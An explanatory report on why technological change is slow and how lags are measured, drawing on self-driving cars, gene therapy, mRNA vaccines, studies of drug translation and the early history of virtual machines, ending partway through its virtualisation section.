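# Why technological progress is often slow, and what that means for forecasting transformative change

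## Stages of a technology, and how delay is measured

Technological change is the process by which people invent new methods and devices, turn them into products and adopt them across an economy. It often takes decades. Engineers in Bavaria had a van steering itself along a motorway in 1987, but the public could not order a ride in a driverless car until 2020. Historians and economists study why such gaps are so long, and forecasters ask whether past delays can help predict when the next large change will come, including any change from artificial intelligence (AI).

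People use the word "slow" for very different intervals, so this report defines its terms. An invention is the first working demonstration of a new method or device. Innovation turns an invention into a product or treatment that people can use, and diffusion is the spread of a usable technology through firms, institutions and households. A lag is the time between two stated events in a technology's history, such as the first idea and the first approved product. A setback is an event that stops or reverses work, as the death of a trial participant did in gene therapy. Slow work alone is not a setback. Transformative change is change in the economy or daily life on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which most successful technologies never produce.

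*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan based on joint work with Sayash Kapoor, uses the same stages but divides diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation. Each stage has its own measure. Benchmarks, which are standardised tests, track methods. Uplift studies measure how much a product helps its users. Surveys count early adopters, and economic indicators track adaptation. Measures can disagree even within one stage. Narayanan compares an estimate that 40% of American adults were using generative AI with an estimate that only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours involved it. Both estimates come from the technology's first years, but they show that diffusion can look much faster when measured by the number of users than by the share of working hours.

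### Brooks's four time scales

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives durations for the stages in a similar scheme. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argues that people make bad predictions because they jump from one time scale to another without noticing.

According to Brooks, new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and some take much longer because of false starts or a single hard step. A gold rush often follows, with major variations on the same idea arriving every six months or so. Brooks also gives hype its own time scale, but offers examples rather than a duration. In one, advertisements for "AI agents" on San Francisco buses went from none in mid-2025 to nearly all of the AI advertising there by the time Brooks wrote. Deployment at scale takes twenty years or more for software, even though an extra copy costs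 nothing to make, and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years of continuous deployment at scale. Brooks's examples include domestic electrification, commercial air travel and container shipping, so this last time scale covers changes well short of transformative change as defined above. Brooks leaves it unclear whether the fifty years begin when deployment starts or only once it reaches scale, a difference of at least twenty years by Brooks's own figures.

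Brooks generalised these durations from cases he chose. He gives no rule for choosing them and no list of technologies that spread quickly, and the durations depend on which milestones one measures between. In neural networks, the main research example, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational model of neurons in 1943, Bernard Widrow's version became the standard one in 1960, deep networks took over image labelling in 2012, and large language models followed about a decade later. Brooks calls this sixty years of research, which is roughly the time from 1960 to the language models. Counting from 1943 gives nearly eighty years, while the seventeen years from the first model to the standard one fall within the ten-to-twenty-year band.

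The start and end dates in the software example are also loose. Brooks measures the delay up to 2012, when Microsoft adopted Linux, a free operating system modelled on Unix. That is 21 years after Linux began in 1991, or 43 years after Unix began in 1969. But Microsoft sold the dominant rival system and had more reason than almost anyone to resist Linux, so its adoption is a late marker. Brooks notes that every computer science graduate student had heard of Linux within five years.

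The durations could still be right despite these problems. They are an experienced engineer's rules of thumb, and Brooks has elsewhere published dated predictions that can be tested more strictly. His argument is weakest where it extends the past cases to the future. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that there is "no reason to assume that this time is different", but a handful of selected histories cannot show whether the cycles are shortening.

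### Self-driving cars, dated several ways

Brooks's hardware example is the self-driving car, whose history is documented well enough to show how much a measured lag depends on the start and end dates chosen.

The start of self-driving cars could be dated to 1977, when a robotics laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, presented a prototype that drove automatically on a dedicated circuit, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *A brief history of the autonomous vehicle*. Brooks starts with Ernst Dickmanns, whose group at the Bundeswehr university in Munich fitted a five-ton Mercedes van with cameras and computers. In the summer of 1987 the van covered more than 20 kilometres of Autobahn at speeds up to 96 km/h, its maximum, according to the group's chronology on the website Dyna-Vision. Dyna-Vision's *Road recognition and vehicle guidance* places the run near Dingolfing, north-east of Munich, on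 a stretch free of obstacles, and Lifehacker reports that the test licence required at least one person on board. The van had very little computing power. A paper by its team in *XVIIth ISPRS Congress (Part B5)* lists one PC with an Intel 80286 chip and a set of still simpler processors.

Later, in 1994, two of the project's cars drove in traffic on a three-lane motorway near Paris at up to 130 km/h, changing lanes by themselves once the safety driver had agreed. A year later one of them drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark, covering about 95% of the distance autonomously. In 2001 the US Congress set a goal that a third of ground combat vehicles should be able to drive themselves by 2015, which prompted DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to stage a series of races.

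The last of DARPA's driverless-car races, the Urban Challenge, took place on 3 November 2007 with 11 vehicles on a course of suburban and urban roads, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Racing Wins $2M DARPA Urban Challenge*. The vehicles had to merge, pass, park and negotiate intersections in traffic, and six of them finished. Two of the six overran the six-hour limit, and the winner averaged about 14 miles an hour (23 km/h), according to The Engineer's *Boss wins the race*. That is about a quarter of the speed the Munich van had reached twenty years earlier. But the van drove on an empty motorway, and driving in a town with other cars is a different problem, so the lower speed was not a regression. For the same reason, it is not obvious which of the two events should count as the invention of the driverless car.

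The end of the lag is no easier to date. In October 2015, Google's self-driving project, later Waymo, gave a blind man, Steve Mahan, a ride through Austin in a small car with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Waymo (2020) describes it as the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads. The company launched its Waymo One app in Phoenix in late 2018, but with a safety driver in every vehicle, as New Atlas notes. From the summer of 2019, a few hundred selected customers rode without a safety driver under non-disclosure agreements, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). Waymo opened the driverless service to the public on 8 October 2020.

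Fleets were still small in late 2026. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. A safety recall in November covered 4,488, apparently the whole fleet, as Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports. Of the Chinese operators, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and WeRide more than 2,300 at the end of October, according to 刘 (2026), in *Robotaxi盈利拐点初现？*. That makes roughly 9,500 for three companies, with Baidu and others on top. (Brooks writes of about 4,000 Waymo vehicles licensed for San Francisco alone, which looks like the national total; Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays a Bloomberg estimate of just over 1,200 for that area. The correction only strengthens Brooks's point about scale.)

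With these dates, the lag in calendar years comes out as follows.

| End point | From the 1977 test circuit | From the 1987 Autobahn run | From the 2007 Urban Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015: one driverless ride on public streets | 38 | 28 | 8 |
| 2018: ride-hailing app, with safety drivers | 41 | 31 | 11 |
| 2019: selected customers, no safety driver | 42 | 32 | 12 |
| 2020: driverless service open to the public | 43 | 33 | 13 |
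| 2026: fleets of several thousand | 49 | 39 | 19 |

Every figure describes the same technology and uses a sound date, yet the longest is six times the shortest. The right figure depends on what it is used for. Someone looking at a new robot that works in an empty laboratory might reasonably compare it with the 1987 van and expect a wait of three decades. If the robot already copes with a cluttered, realistic setting, 2007 is a closer match, and the more relevant lag is 13 years. A forecaster should not pick the start date after seeing which answer it gives, or measure one technology from its first sketch and another from its first convincing trial.

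Other end points would make the lag longer. Pony.ai and WeRide both say their robotaxis in Guangzhou now earn more than they cost to run, but each company spent more on research and development in the third quarter of 2026 than it took in as revenue, according to 刘, so the table doesn't include a robotaxi business that pays for its own development. The lag also depends on location. Munich, where Dickmanns's group worked, still had only trials with safety staff on board in November 2026, and Waymo planned to open a driverless service there at the end of 2027, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *München wird zum Robotaxi-Labor*. The lag in Munich, measured from 1987, is therefore 39 years so far.

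A technology can even lose an end point it has already reached. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November 2026, after three of the company's cars entered a construction closure and another tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then withdrew freeway trips across the country. Its recall documents list 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or an injury, according to Rivers. This is a setback in the strict sense, and it happened in the setting where the technology had first succeeded, although the van of 1987 met no roadworks.

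### Three claims about slowness

The history of self-driving cars also helps distinguish three claims that are often made together: that research is slow, that products are slow to arrive, and that social effects are slow to appear.

The research stage fits Brooks's range. Dickmanns's group set machine vision as its long-term goal in 1977 and had the van on the Autobahn ten years later, though driving in town took the field another twenty years. The product then took 13 years to get from the Urban Challenge to the public launch in Phoenix. Much of the difficulty in that stage comes from what Narayanan calls the gap between capability and reliability, because a car that can handle nearly every street may still be unfit to carry strangers unattended. As for social effects, six years of public service have produced a busy local business. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles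 Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, although nearly half the miles its cars drove carried no passenger. Driverless cars had never been used on this scale, but they are still a long way from changing how most people travel.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A run of rapid laboratory results does not refute the view that adoption will take decades. The slow electrification of factories, which Narayanan cites as a precedent for AI, is evidence about how firms reorganise and has little bearing on how fast researchers find new methods. Narayanan thinks progress is limited at every stage, from herding among researchers to laws and norms, and expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. A critic could accept the limits on adoption but reject the one on research.

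But the stages affect one another. Narayanan argues that adoption limits the pace of innovation because some products, such as self-driving cars, improve only through use. The Chinese firm Momenta, which is testing robotaxis in Munich, trains its software on awkward situations from ordinary cars, more than 1.4 million of which carry its driver-assistance system. A company without such a fleet has to build one, and the fleet cannot grow quickly until the product is good. Slow diffusion can therefore hold back the technology itself, and a forecast that simply adds up a separate delay for each stage will miss this.

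Behind lags of this kind lie several causes, which differ a good deal in how far money, talent or better tools could shorten them:

- setbacks that halt a field or drive away its funding;
- missing complements, meaning other things that must exist before a technology is useful, such as hardware, data, skills or rules;
- the time firms and households need to reorganise around a new technology;
- long chains of small improvements, each building on earlier ones;
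- a growing amount of research needed for each further advance;
- experiments and clinical trials that take a certain time however many people work on them.

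## Setbacks in biology: gene therapy and mRNA vaccines

Gene therapy and mRNA vaccines took decades to go from idea to product, and their histories are detailed enough to separate accidents from other causes of delay. Gene therapy treats a disease by adding or altering genes in a patient's cells. An mRNA vaccine delivers messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. The patient's cells then briefly make a piece of a virus, and the immune system learns to recognise it.

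### Gene therapy up to the first trials

In 1966 the geneticist Edward Tatum suggested that viruses could carry useful genes into a patient's cells, according to the review *Historical and Clinical Experiences of Gene Therapy for Solid Cancers in China*. Viruses used this way are called vectors. A team led by Stanfield Rogers made the first attempt a few years later, on two girls with a urea cycle disorder, an inherited disease in which the body cannot properly dispose of the nitrogen from protein. The girls lacked the enzyme arginase, so the team gave them a rabbit virus that they believed carried an arginase gene. According to *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy*, neither the girls' arginine levels nor the course of their disease changed. The virus has no arginase gene, but nobody could yet read a virus's DNA to check.

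Theodore Friedmann and Richard Roblin made the case for gene therapy in *Science* in 1972. They supported further research but opposed more attempts on patients for the time being, because biologists understood too little about how human cells regulate genes and knew nothing about the side effects. Researchers developed the missing tools over the next fifteen years or so. They used enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences to isolate and copy single genes, and in the 1980s they learned to replace a virus's genes with a human one.

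The first approved gene therapy trial began in the United States in September 1990 and treated two children with adenosine deaminase (ADA) deficiency, which leaves a child without a working immune system. Doctors took T cells, a type of white blood cell, from the children's blood, used a retrovirus to add a working ADA gene, and returned the cells. T-cell counts became normal in both children, according to *Gene therapy on the move*, but both stayed on injections of the missing enzyme, so the trial could not show that the gene alone was enough. The retrovirus had reached few cells, and the corrected cells did not last long in the body. Later teams put the gene into blood stem cells, which produce new blood cells for life, and first gave patients a mild conditioning treatment to help the stem cells settle.

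The invention of gene therapy is therefore hard to date. The 1990 trial showed that doctors could transfer a gene safely, but the first clear cures were reported in 2000, when doctors in Paris restored the immune systems of infants with a related disease, X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (X-SCID). Both results fell short of early expectations. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* says that when trials began, people predicted gene therapy would be treating single-gene diseases in less than a decade.

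### Two safety failures and a long slump

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a urea cycle disorder, joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. Doctors used an adenovirus, a relative of some common cold viruses, to carry the gene he lacked, and injected it into the artery that supplies the liver. His immune system reacted far more strongly than those of the other participants, several organs failed, and he died four days later. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that two monkeys had died of similar liver damage in earlier tests, though researchers at the time thought adenoviruses were reasonably safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later found that the consent form had omitted the monkeys' deaths and that Gelsinger's ammonia level had been too high under the trial's rules. The university suspended its research, and regulators tightened oversight of the field.

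The next setback came from the same Paris trial that had produced the first cures. In August 2002 one of the treated children developed an illness resembling leukaemia, and by January 2003 doctors had found a second case. The retrovirus inserted its gene at unpredictable places in the children's DNA. In some cells the gene landed near *LMO2*, a gene that can drive cell growth, and switched *LMO2* on. Five of 20 X-SCID patients developed leukaemia, according to *Gene therapy of rare diseases as a milestone in medicine*, and one of them died. A sixth case appeared about 15 years later. In January 2003 the FDA halted all trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells, and it eased the ban in April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*.

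The American ban lasted about three months, but the field slumped for years. *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle* attributes the slump to a sharp fall in grants for basic research, preclinical work and vector production. Without vectors and preclinical data, researchers had little to base new trials on, and the number of trials worldwide did not rise steadily between 1999 and 2015. In late 2010, *Scientific regress*, a column in Scientific American, still called gene therapy "a big bust".

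Lack of money may not have been the root cause. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, cite their group's earlier finding that gene-therapy programmes begun early in the technology's growth all failed, and that successful products entered trials only when the technology was close to maturity. If that is right, extra money for clinical trials in the 1990s would mostly have funded more failed trials. Extra money for vector research might have helped, since better vectors were a large part of what the field needed to mature.

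### Better vectors, first approvals and CRISPR

Safer vectors became available from 2007, according to *20 Years of Legislation*, and successful trials followed in inherited blindness, haemophilia and several blood diseases. The newer retroviral vectors lacked the viral switches that had turned on neighbouring genes such as *LMO2*. Researchers turned to adeno-associated virus (AAV) for the eye and the liver. AAV seldom inserts itself into a patient's chromosomes and usually provokes a milder immune reaction than adenovirus.

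China licensed a gene therapy for head and neck cancer in 2003. Europe's first, Glybera, treated a very rare disorder of fat metabolism and reached the market in 2012. A retrospective study of 19 patients suggested that it reduced attacks of pancreatitis, but its maker let the licence lapse in 2017 because of the cost of manufacturing and follow-up trials, according to *Nucleic Acid–Based Therapeutics in Orphan Neurological Disorders*. That year the FDA approved its first three gene therapies, two for blood cancers and one for an inherited form of blindness, as *How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?* describes. Europe licensed a gene therapy for ADA deficiency in 2016, 26 years after the 1990 trial in the same disease.

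CRISPR treatments developed faster. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program this bacterial defence system to cut DNA at a chosen sequence, and in November 2023 Britain approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease and beta-thalassaemia. *UK approves CRISPR gene therapy for children aged five and over* (Delange, 2026) reports that Britain extended the approval to that age group three years later. But the eleven years from laboratory to approval exclude much of the work, because earlier gene therapy research had already produced many of the complementary techniques CRISPR needed. To treat a patient with Casgevy, doctors remove blood stem cells, alter them, give the patient chemotherapy and put the cells back, a procedure that gene therapists had spent the 1990s and 2000s learning to do.

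### Baby KJ and the difficulty of doing it twice

KJ Muldoon, an American baby, had a urea cycle disorder, as Gelsinger and Rogers's patients did. His was carbamoyl phosphate synthetase 1 (CPS1) deficiency, which affects about one person in 1.3 million, according to *Building CRISPR-Based Gene-Editing Platforms for Personalized Medicine*. An estimated half of children with the severe form die in early infancy.

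A team at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Pennsylvania identified the mutation by sequencing KJ's genome and grew liver cells that carried it. They designed a base editor, a form of CRISPR that changes a single letter of DNA, and tested its safety in mice and monkeys. They had the drug ready within six months of KJ's birth, according to *CRISPR Technology*. The FDA approved their single-patient application within a week, and KJ received the first infusion on 25 February 2025. Over the next seven weeks he tolerated more protein, and his doctors halved the dose of a drug that removes excess nitrogen. They reported no serious adverse events. These signs are encouraging, but they come from one child, and *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism* rightly cautions that they don't show the method works in general.

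The drug that KJ received will not work for anyone else. Replacing its guide, the short piece of RNA that steers the editor to the right place in the genome, could adapt it to other mutations that affect the liver. Regulators would normally treat each version as a new drug that needs its own long and expensive studies, CHOP explains. By October 2025 the team had agreed with the FDA on the design of an "umbrella" trial that would count all versions as one drug and cover seven urea cycle disorders. Success in as few as five to ten patients might be enough for approval. The team also expected to cut production time from six months to three or four, according to Scientific American.

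Events in 2026 were less encouraging. On 23 February the FDA launched guidance on approving individualised therapies that have a "plausible mechanism" (Walrath and Oldach, 2026, *FDA says it wants individualized medicines. Can we get there?*). In March EveryONE Medicines, a company built around bespoke treatments, announced that it would close. A person familiar with the decision blamed the new framework, which still required a separate application for each drug (BioSpace, *Gene therapy leaders aim to help more Baby KJs*). At the end of March KJ's own doctors said that the FDA's manufacturing and quality requirements could put such treatments beyond the means of any academic group (STAT, *Baby KJ scientists hit speed bump*). The background to these requirements includes the deaths of three patients in 2025 after they received gene therapies that used a single company's AAV vector. The FDA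 withdrew the status that would have let the company reuse data on that vector in new applications.

Citing the doctors' complaint, the biotech writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) argues in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* that the team has all the science it needs and that manufacturing costs, which regulation partly drives, stop it from treating the next child easily. Her argument is fair for the next patient with a suitable liver disease but less convincing for patients in general, since current lipid nanoparticles mostly end up in the liver and many genetic diseases damage the brain or muscles. Speed is also still a technical problem. The umbrella trial's registration allows up to eight months to develop and evaluate each participant's editor, a long time in a disease that can kill within weeks of birth.

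By 17 September 2026 the umbrella trial was recruiting, with seven planned participants. Li and Li (2026), in *Individualized and Platform-Designated Gene-Editing Studies in the Registered Clinical Record*, found 148 gene-editing trials on the main American register, only two of which described designing a product for each participant. Their count does not include treatments given to single patients as medical care, as KJ's was. According to Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*, the FDA added guidance in October on an approval framework for therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease.

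### mRNA: what was missing before 2020

KJ's gene editor travelled to his liver as mRNA inside lipid nanoparticles, which are tiny balls of fat. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 use the same combination, which took almost as long to develop as gene therapy did.

Sydney Brenner, François Jacob, Matthew Meselson and others discovered mRNA in 1961. Researchers needed a way to make it before they could use it as a medicine, and in 1984 a group at Harvard produced working mRNA in the laboratory with an enzyme from a virus. In 1990 a team led by Jon Wolff at the University of Wisconsin injected mRNA into the muscles of mice, and the muscles made the corresponding protein. 1990 is therefore a reasonable date for the invention. Three years later a French team used mRNA to provoke an immune response to influenza in mice.

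Two obstacles kept these experiments from leading quickly to a vaccine. mRNA is hard to deliver into cells because enzymes in blood and tissue quickly destroy it, and because it is too large and too highly charged to enter cells easily. The immune system also treats RNA from outside the body as a sign of infection, and responds with inflammation and by shutting down the protein production that the vaccine depends on. Many researchers preferred DNA, which is more stable. Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, repeatedly failed to win grants for work on mRNA, and the university demoted her in 1995.

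Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman solved much of the immune problem in a 2005 paper in *Immunity*. They exposed human immune cells to RNA from several sources and found little reaction to some natural kinds that contain many chemically modified building blocks (nucleosides). They then made RNA with modified nucleosides such as pseudouridine in place of the ordinary ones, and it also provoked little reaction. In 2008 they reported that mRNA with pseudouridine also produced more protein. Both of the successful mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in 2020 use a close relative of pseudouridine throughout. The German company CureVac used unmodified mRNA, and its vaccine was only about 48% effective in a large trial in 2021. This suggests that the modification mattered, but CureVac's vaccine also used a lower dose and was tested against newer variants of the virus.

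Lipid nanoparticles, developed in another field, solved the problem of mRNA's fragility. Chemists including Pieter Cullis in Vancouver had worked on them for years, partly to deliver short strands of RNA that switch genes off. The crucial ingredient is a lipid that carries almost no charge in the blood but becomes positively charged in the acidic compartment where a cell first holds the particle, which helps the RNA escape into the rest of the cell. In 2018 the FDA approved a drug that used such particles to treat a rare nerve disease, so makers of mRNA vaccines could start from a delivery system already used in an approved product.

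A vaccine also needs the right target. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape in the process, and the most useful antibodies recognise its shape before entry. Barney Graham, Jason McLellan and colleagues had faced the same problem with respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). An RSV vaccine trial in the 1960s had made the disease worse, and two children had died. In 2013 they stabilised the equivalent RSV protein in its pre-entry shape. By 2017 they and others had done the same for the MERS coronavirus spike by changing two of its amino acids. The same two changes worked on the new coronavirus in 2020.

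Funding for mRNA research came late. BioNTech started in 2008 and Moderna in 2010, and DARPA awarded Moderna up to $25 million in 2013. By 2019, companies had run small trials of mRNA vaccines against rabies and influenza, but nobody had tested one in a trial large enough to show whether it prevented disease.

### How the last step took less than a year

Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Within two days, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the sequence of their vaccine, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published, and the FDA authorised both that vaccine and Moderna's later that month.

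Vaccine trials normally go through three phases. The first checks safety and dose in a few dozen people, the second extends this to hundreds, and the third compares the vaccine with a placebo in thousands. Developers usually finish one phase and study the results before paying for the next. In 2020 they overlapped the steps:

- Moderna gave the vaccine to its first volunteers while tests of whether it protected animals were still under way.
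- Pfizer and BioNTech tested several candidates in people at the same time, then ran phases 2 and 3 as a single trial.
- Moderna began phase 3 on 27 July, before it had finished phase 2.
- Manufacturers made doses in bulk before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.
- Regulators in Europe examined data as they came in, instead of waiting for a complete application.

Most of this saved time by taking on financial risk. If a vaccine had failed, its maker would have had to throw away the doses and would have run the later trials for nothing. The US government took on much of that risk, committing about $2.5 billion to Moderna's vaccine and promising Pfizer $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses if the vaccine won authorisation.

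The large trials were not cut short in the same way. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people and recorded 196 cases of COVID-19, 185 of them in the placebo group. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 and recorded 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. The FDA also insisted on a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose. Cases accumulated quickly because the virus was spreading fast, and the same trial of a vaccine against a rare disease would have taken far longer.

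"Under a year" is therefore accurate for the step from a virus's genome to an authorised vaccine, with every other component already in place. Authorisation came 15 years after the 2005 paper, 30 years after the 1990 mouse experiment and 59 years after the discovery of mRNA.

### Which delays more researchers could have shortened

The delays in the two histories fall into five kinds, though some belong to more than one.

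| Delay | Main kind | What ended or eased it |
|---|---|---|
| No means of isolating a gene or checking what a virus carried, 1966 to the 1980s | Scientific obstacle | DNA-cutting enzymes, sequencing, engineered viruses |
| Corrected cells too few and too short-lived, 1990s | Scientific obstacle | Treating stem cells, better gene transfer |
| Gelsinger's death, 1999 | Safety failure | Closer oversight, different vectors |
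| Leukaemias after gene therapy, from 2002 | Safety failure | Vectors without the viral switches |
| Scarce grants and vectors after 1999 | Lack of money | Successful trials after 2007 |
| Glybera's withdrawal, 2017 | Manufacturing and trial costs | Nothing, for this drug |
| Adapting KJ's treatment to other children, 2025–26 | Regulation and manufacturing | Umbrella trial; cost still unresolved |
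| Fragile mRNA that could not enter cells | Scientific obstacle | Lipid nanoparticles |
| Immune reaction to mRNA | Scientific obstacle | Modified nucleosides |
| Little support for mRNA research before about 2010 | Lack of money | New companies and public grants |
| Making vaccine doses by the hundred million, 2020 | Manufacturing | Government money paid or promised in advance |

Of these setbacks, the immune reaction to mRNA is the one that more researchers could most plausibly have overcome sooner. Few people were working on it, the decisive experiment used ordinary laboratory methods, and the person who did it had struggled for funding for years. But biologists identified the main human receptors that detect foreign RNA only around the turn of the century, so a bigger effort in 1985 would have had much less knowledge to build on.

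A larger effort in the 1990s might also have had safer vectors ready for the Paris trial. Researchers had described a retrovirus with its switches removed in 1986, sixteen years before the first leukaemia, but it was hard to produce in useful quantities. More people and money often help with engineering problems of this sort.

More researchers could have done little to shorten the time that side effects took to appear. The first leukaemias developed about three years after treatment, and the sixth after about fifteen. A larger trial would have revealed the danger with more certainty but hardly any sooner, and it would have exposed more children to it. In Gelsinger's case, the monkey data already contained a warning, so closer attention to known results would have helped more than extra staff. For patients who come after KJ, the doctors complain about the cost of meeting manufacturing standards,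 which more biologists would lower only if some of them found a cheaper way to make and test the drug.

Money can also disappear after a success. In August 2025 the US health department ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

### Are these cases typical?

Famous stories about deaths and neglected researchers are a poor sample, so studies that measured lags across many treatments are a useful comparison.

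Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues measured this lag in a 2008 *Science* paper, which Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes at length. They looked at treatments with at least one clinical study, published between 1990 and 2004, that claimed a benefit and was cited more than 1,000 times. The median time from the first description or patent of the substance to the earliest of these studies was 24 years, and the middle half of cases ranged from 14 to 44 years. Counting from the first description of any treatment in the same class raised the median to 27 years.

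The 24-year figure is hard to interpret because it combines claims that held up, for which the median was 17 years, with claims that later research contradicted or weakened, for which it was 44. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s credited it with implausibly large benefits, so its long lag does not reflect slow development. For treatments that seem to work, 17 years is the better figure, though it too covers only treatments that became famous.

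McNamee and colleagues started from approvals instead. They took the 138 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014 and counted the scientific papers on each drug's biological target over time. For 102 of the drugs, the growth of the literature fitted an S-shaped curve:

log *N*(*t*) = log *L* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *N* is the cumulative number of papers, *L* the level at which it would flatten out, *r* the growth rate and *t*₀ the midpoint. Research on a target counts as "initiated" where the curve accelerates most and as "established" where it slows most. These points fall 1.317/*r* years before and after the midpoint. If a target eventually attracts 10,000 papers, they come at about 7 and 1,400 papers. Initiation therefore comes very early, often before anyone has a drug or even a precise target in mind. For the protein behind cystic fibrosis, it dates to 1976, with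 early studies of how the disease is inherited, although researchers isolated the gene only in 1989.

Measured this way, the median drug took 36 years from initiation to approval. Research on its target took 25 years to become established, and human trials began after 28 or 29 years (the abstract and the results differ). The FDA approved none of the 102 drugs before research on its target was established. Drugs that entered trials before that point spent an average of 11.5 years in testing, compared with 8.5 for the rest. The sample contains no failed drugs, so it cannot show that immature science causes failure, a limitation noted in the paper. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017), a companion study, found a longer average of 44 years for cancer drugs aimed at known targets and for biological products.

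Studies that work backwards from successes leave out the ideas that failed. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) instead followed 101 promising findings published in leading journals between 1979 and 1983. Two decades later, only five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one was in wide use. Findings with an author from industry reached human testing about eight times as fast as other findings. Industry's money and development skills may explain part of this difference, but companies also choose to work on the findings that look easiest to turn into drugs.

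None of these numbers is the single correct lag for medicine. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question*, reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found few that they could compare, because the papers measured different things between different points. The measured lag depends on the start date as much as it did for self-driving cars. McNamee and colleagues checked their method against an earlier study that had found a median lag of 22 years for the first drugs of their kind. For drugs in both studies, McNamee and colleagues started counting 12 years earlier on average.

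With that caution, the two cases seem to have taken a fairly ordinary amount of time. Gene therapy took 40 years from Friedmann and Roblin's article to Glybera, and mRNA vaccines took 30 from the mouse experiment to the first authorisation. Half of the drugs in McNamee and colleagues' sample took 36 years or more, although most came from fields that never suffered a disaster like Gelsinger's death. Disasters probably explain less of the delay than their prominence suggests. Even if gene therapy had not lost the eight years between Gelsinger's death and the safer vectors of 2007, it would have needed 32 years to reach its first European approval.

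## How virtualisation became cloud computing

Virtual machines took about as long as gene therapy to go from an early proposal to a service that anyone could use, although they posed no risk to patients and needed no regulatory approval. An IBM researcher outlined the first experiments in 1964, and Amazon began renting virtual machines to the public in 2006. But IBM already offered its customers a good virtual machine system in 1972, and most of the industry then lost interest for about twenty years. The long lag is therefore weak evidence of how hard the technology was to invent.

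An ordinary computer runs one operating system, such as Windows or Linux, which controls the hardware and shares it among programs. A hypervisor is a program that sits beneath several operating systems and divides the hardware among them. Each operating system, called a guest, runs in a virtual machine, a software copy of a computer with its own share of the processor, memory and disk. If one guest crashes, the others keep running. The owner of a large computer can therefore let many customers use it at the same time, even if they don't trust one another.

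### IBM's virtual machines

Computers were so expensive in the early 1960s that many people had to share each one, and engineers were looking for ways to keep users' programs apart. According to *The Ideal Versus the Real* (Randal, 2019), Bob Nelson of IBM used the term "virtual machine" in his 1964 plan for an experimental computer, the M44, to mean the memory set aside for one program. IBM built the M44/44X at Yorktown Heights around 1965 to study paging, which moves blocks of data between main memory and a slower magnetic drum so that programs can use more main memory than the computer has. Programmers had previously arranged these moves by hand. *Notes on Virtualization* (Herbert, 2015) reports that automatic paging made them two to three times as productive.

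The M44/44X copied its host computer only in part. In the mid-1960s, a group at IBM's Cambridge Scientific Center built CP-40, which ran on a modified System/360 computer and made complete copies, as did its successor, CP-67. CP-40 is the best candidate for the invention of the virtual machine in the modern sense, because software written to run directly on the computer ran inside it unchanged.

According to Herbert, IBM had three reasons for the work. It wanted to give each user of a shared computer a separate virtual machine. It wanted customers to be able to run several of its many System/360 operating systems side by side without rewriting their programs. It also wanted its own programmers to be able to test new system software without taking over a whole computer.

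VM/370, the product that followed in 1972, combined a hypervisor with a simple operating system for individual users and a component that linked machines over a network. Customers often used it to keep an old operating system going while they moved to a new one. Researchers estimated that VM/370 slowed programs by 10 to 15%, which they thought acceptable in return for better security. In 1974 Robert Goldberg, a specialist in the field, wrote that "virtual machines have finally arrived".

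### The Popek–Goldberg condition

Other manufacturers tried to build virtual machines, but some of their computers had features that made this difficult. On DEC's PDP-10, one instruction could switch from the operating system to an ordinary program without alerting the hypervisor. In 1974, Goldberg and Gerald Popek published a general condition for whether a computer could support virtual machines.

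The condition depends on a safety feature of most processors. The operating system normally runs in privileged mode, which lets it control the whole machine. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where the processor blocks certain "privileged" instructions. If a program issues one, the processor stops the program and passes control to the operating system, a transfer called a trap.

A hypervisor can use traps to run a guest in a method that engineers call trap and emulate:

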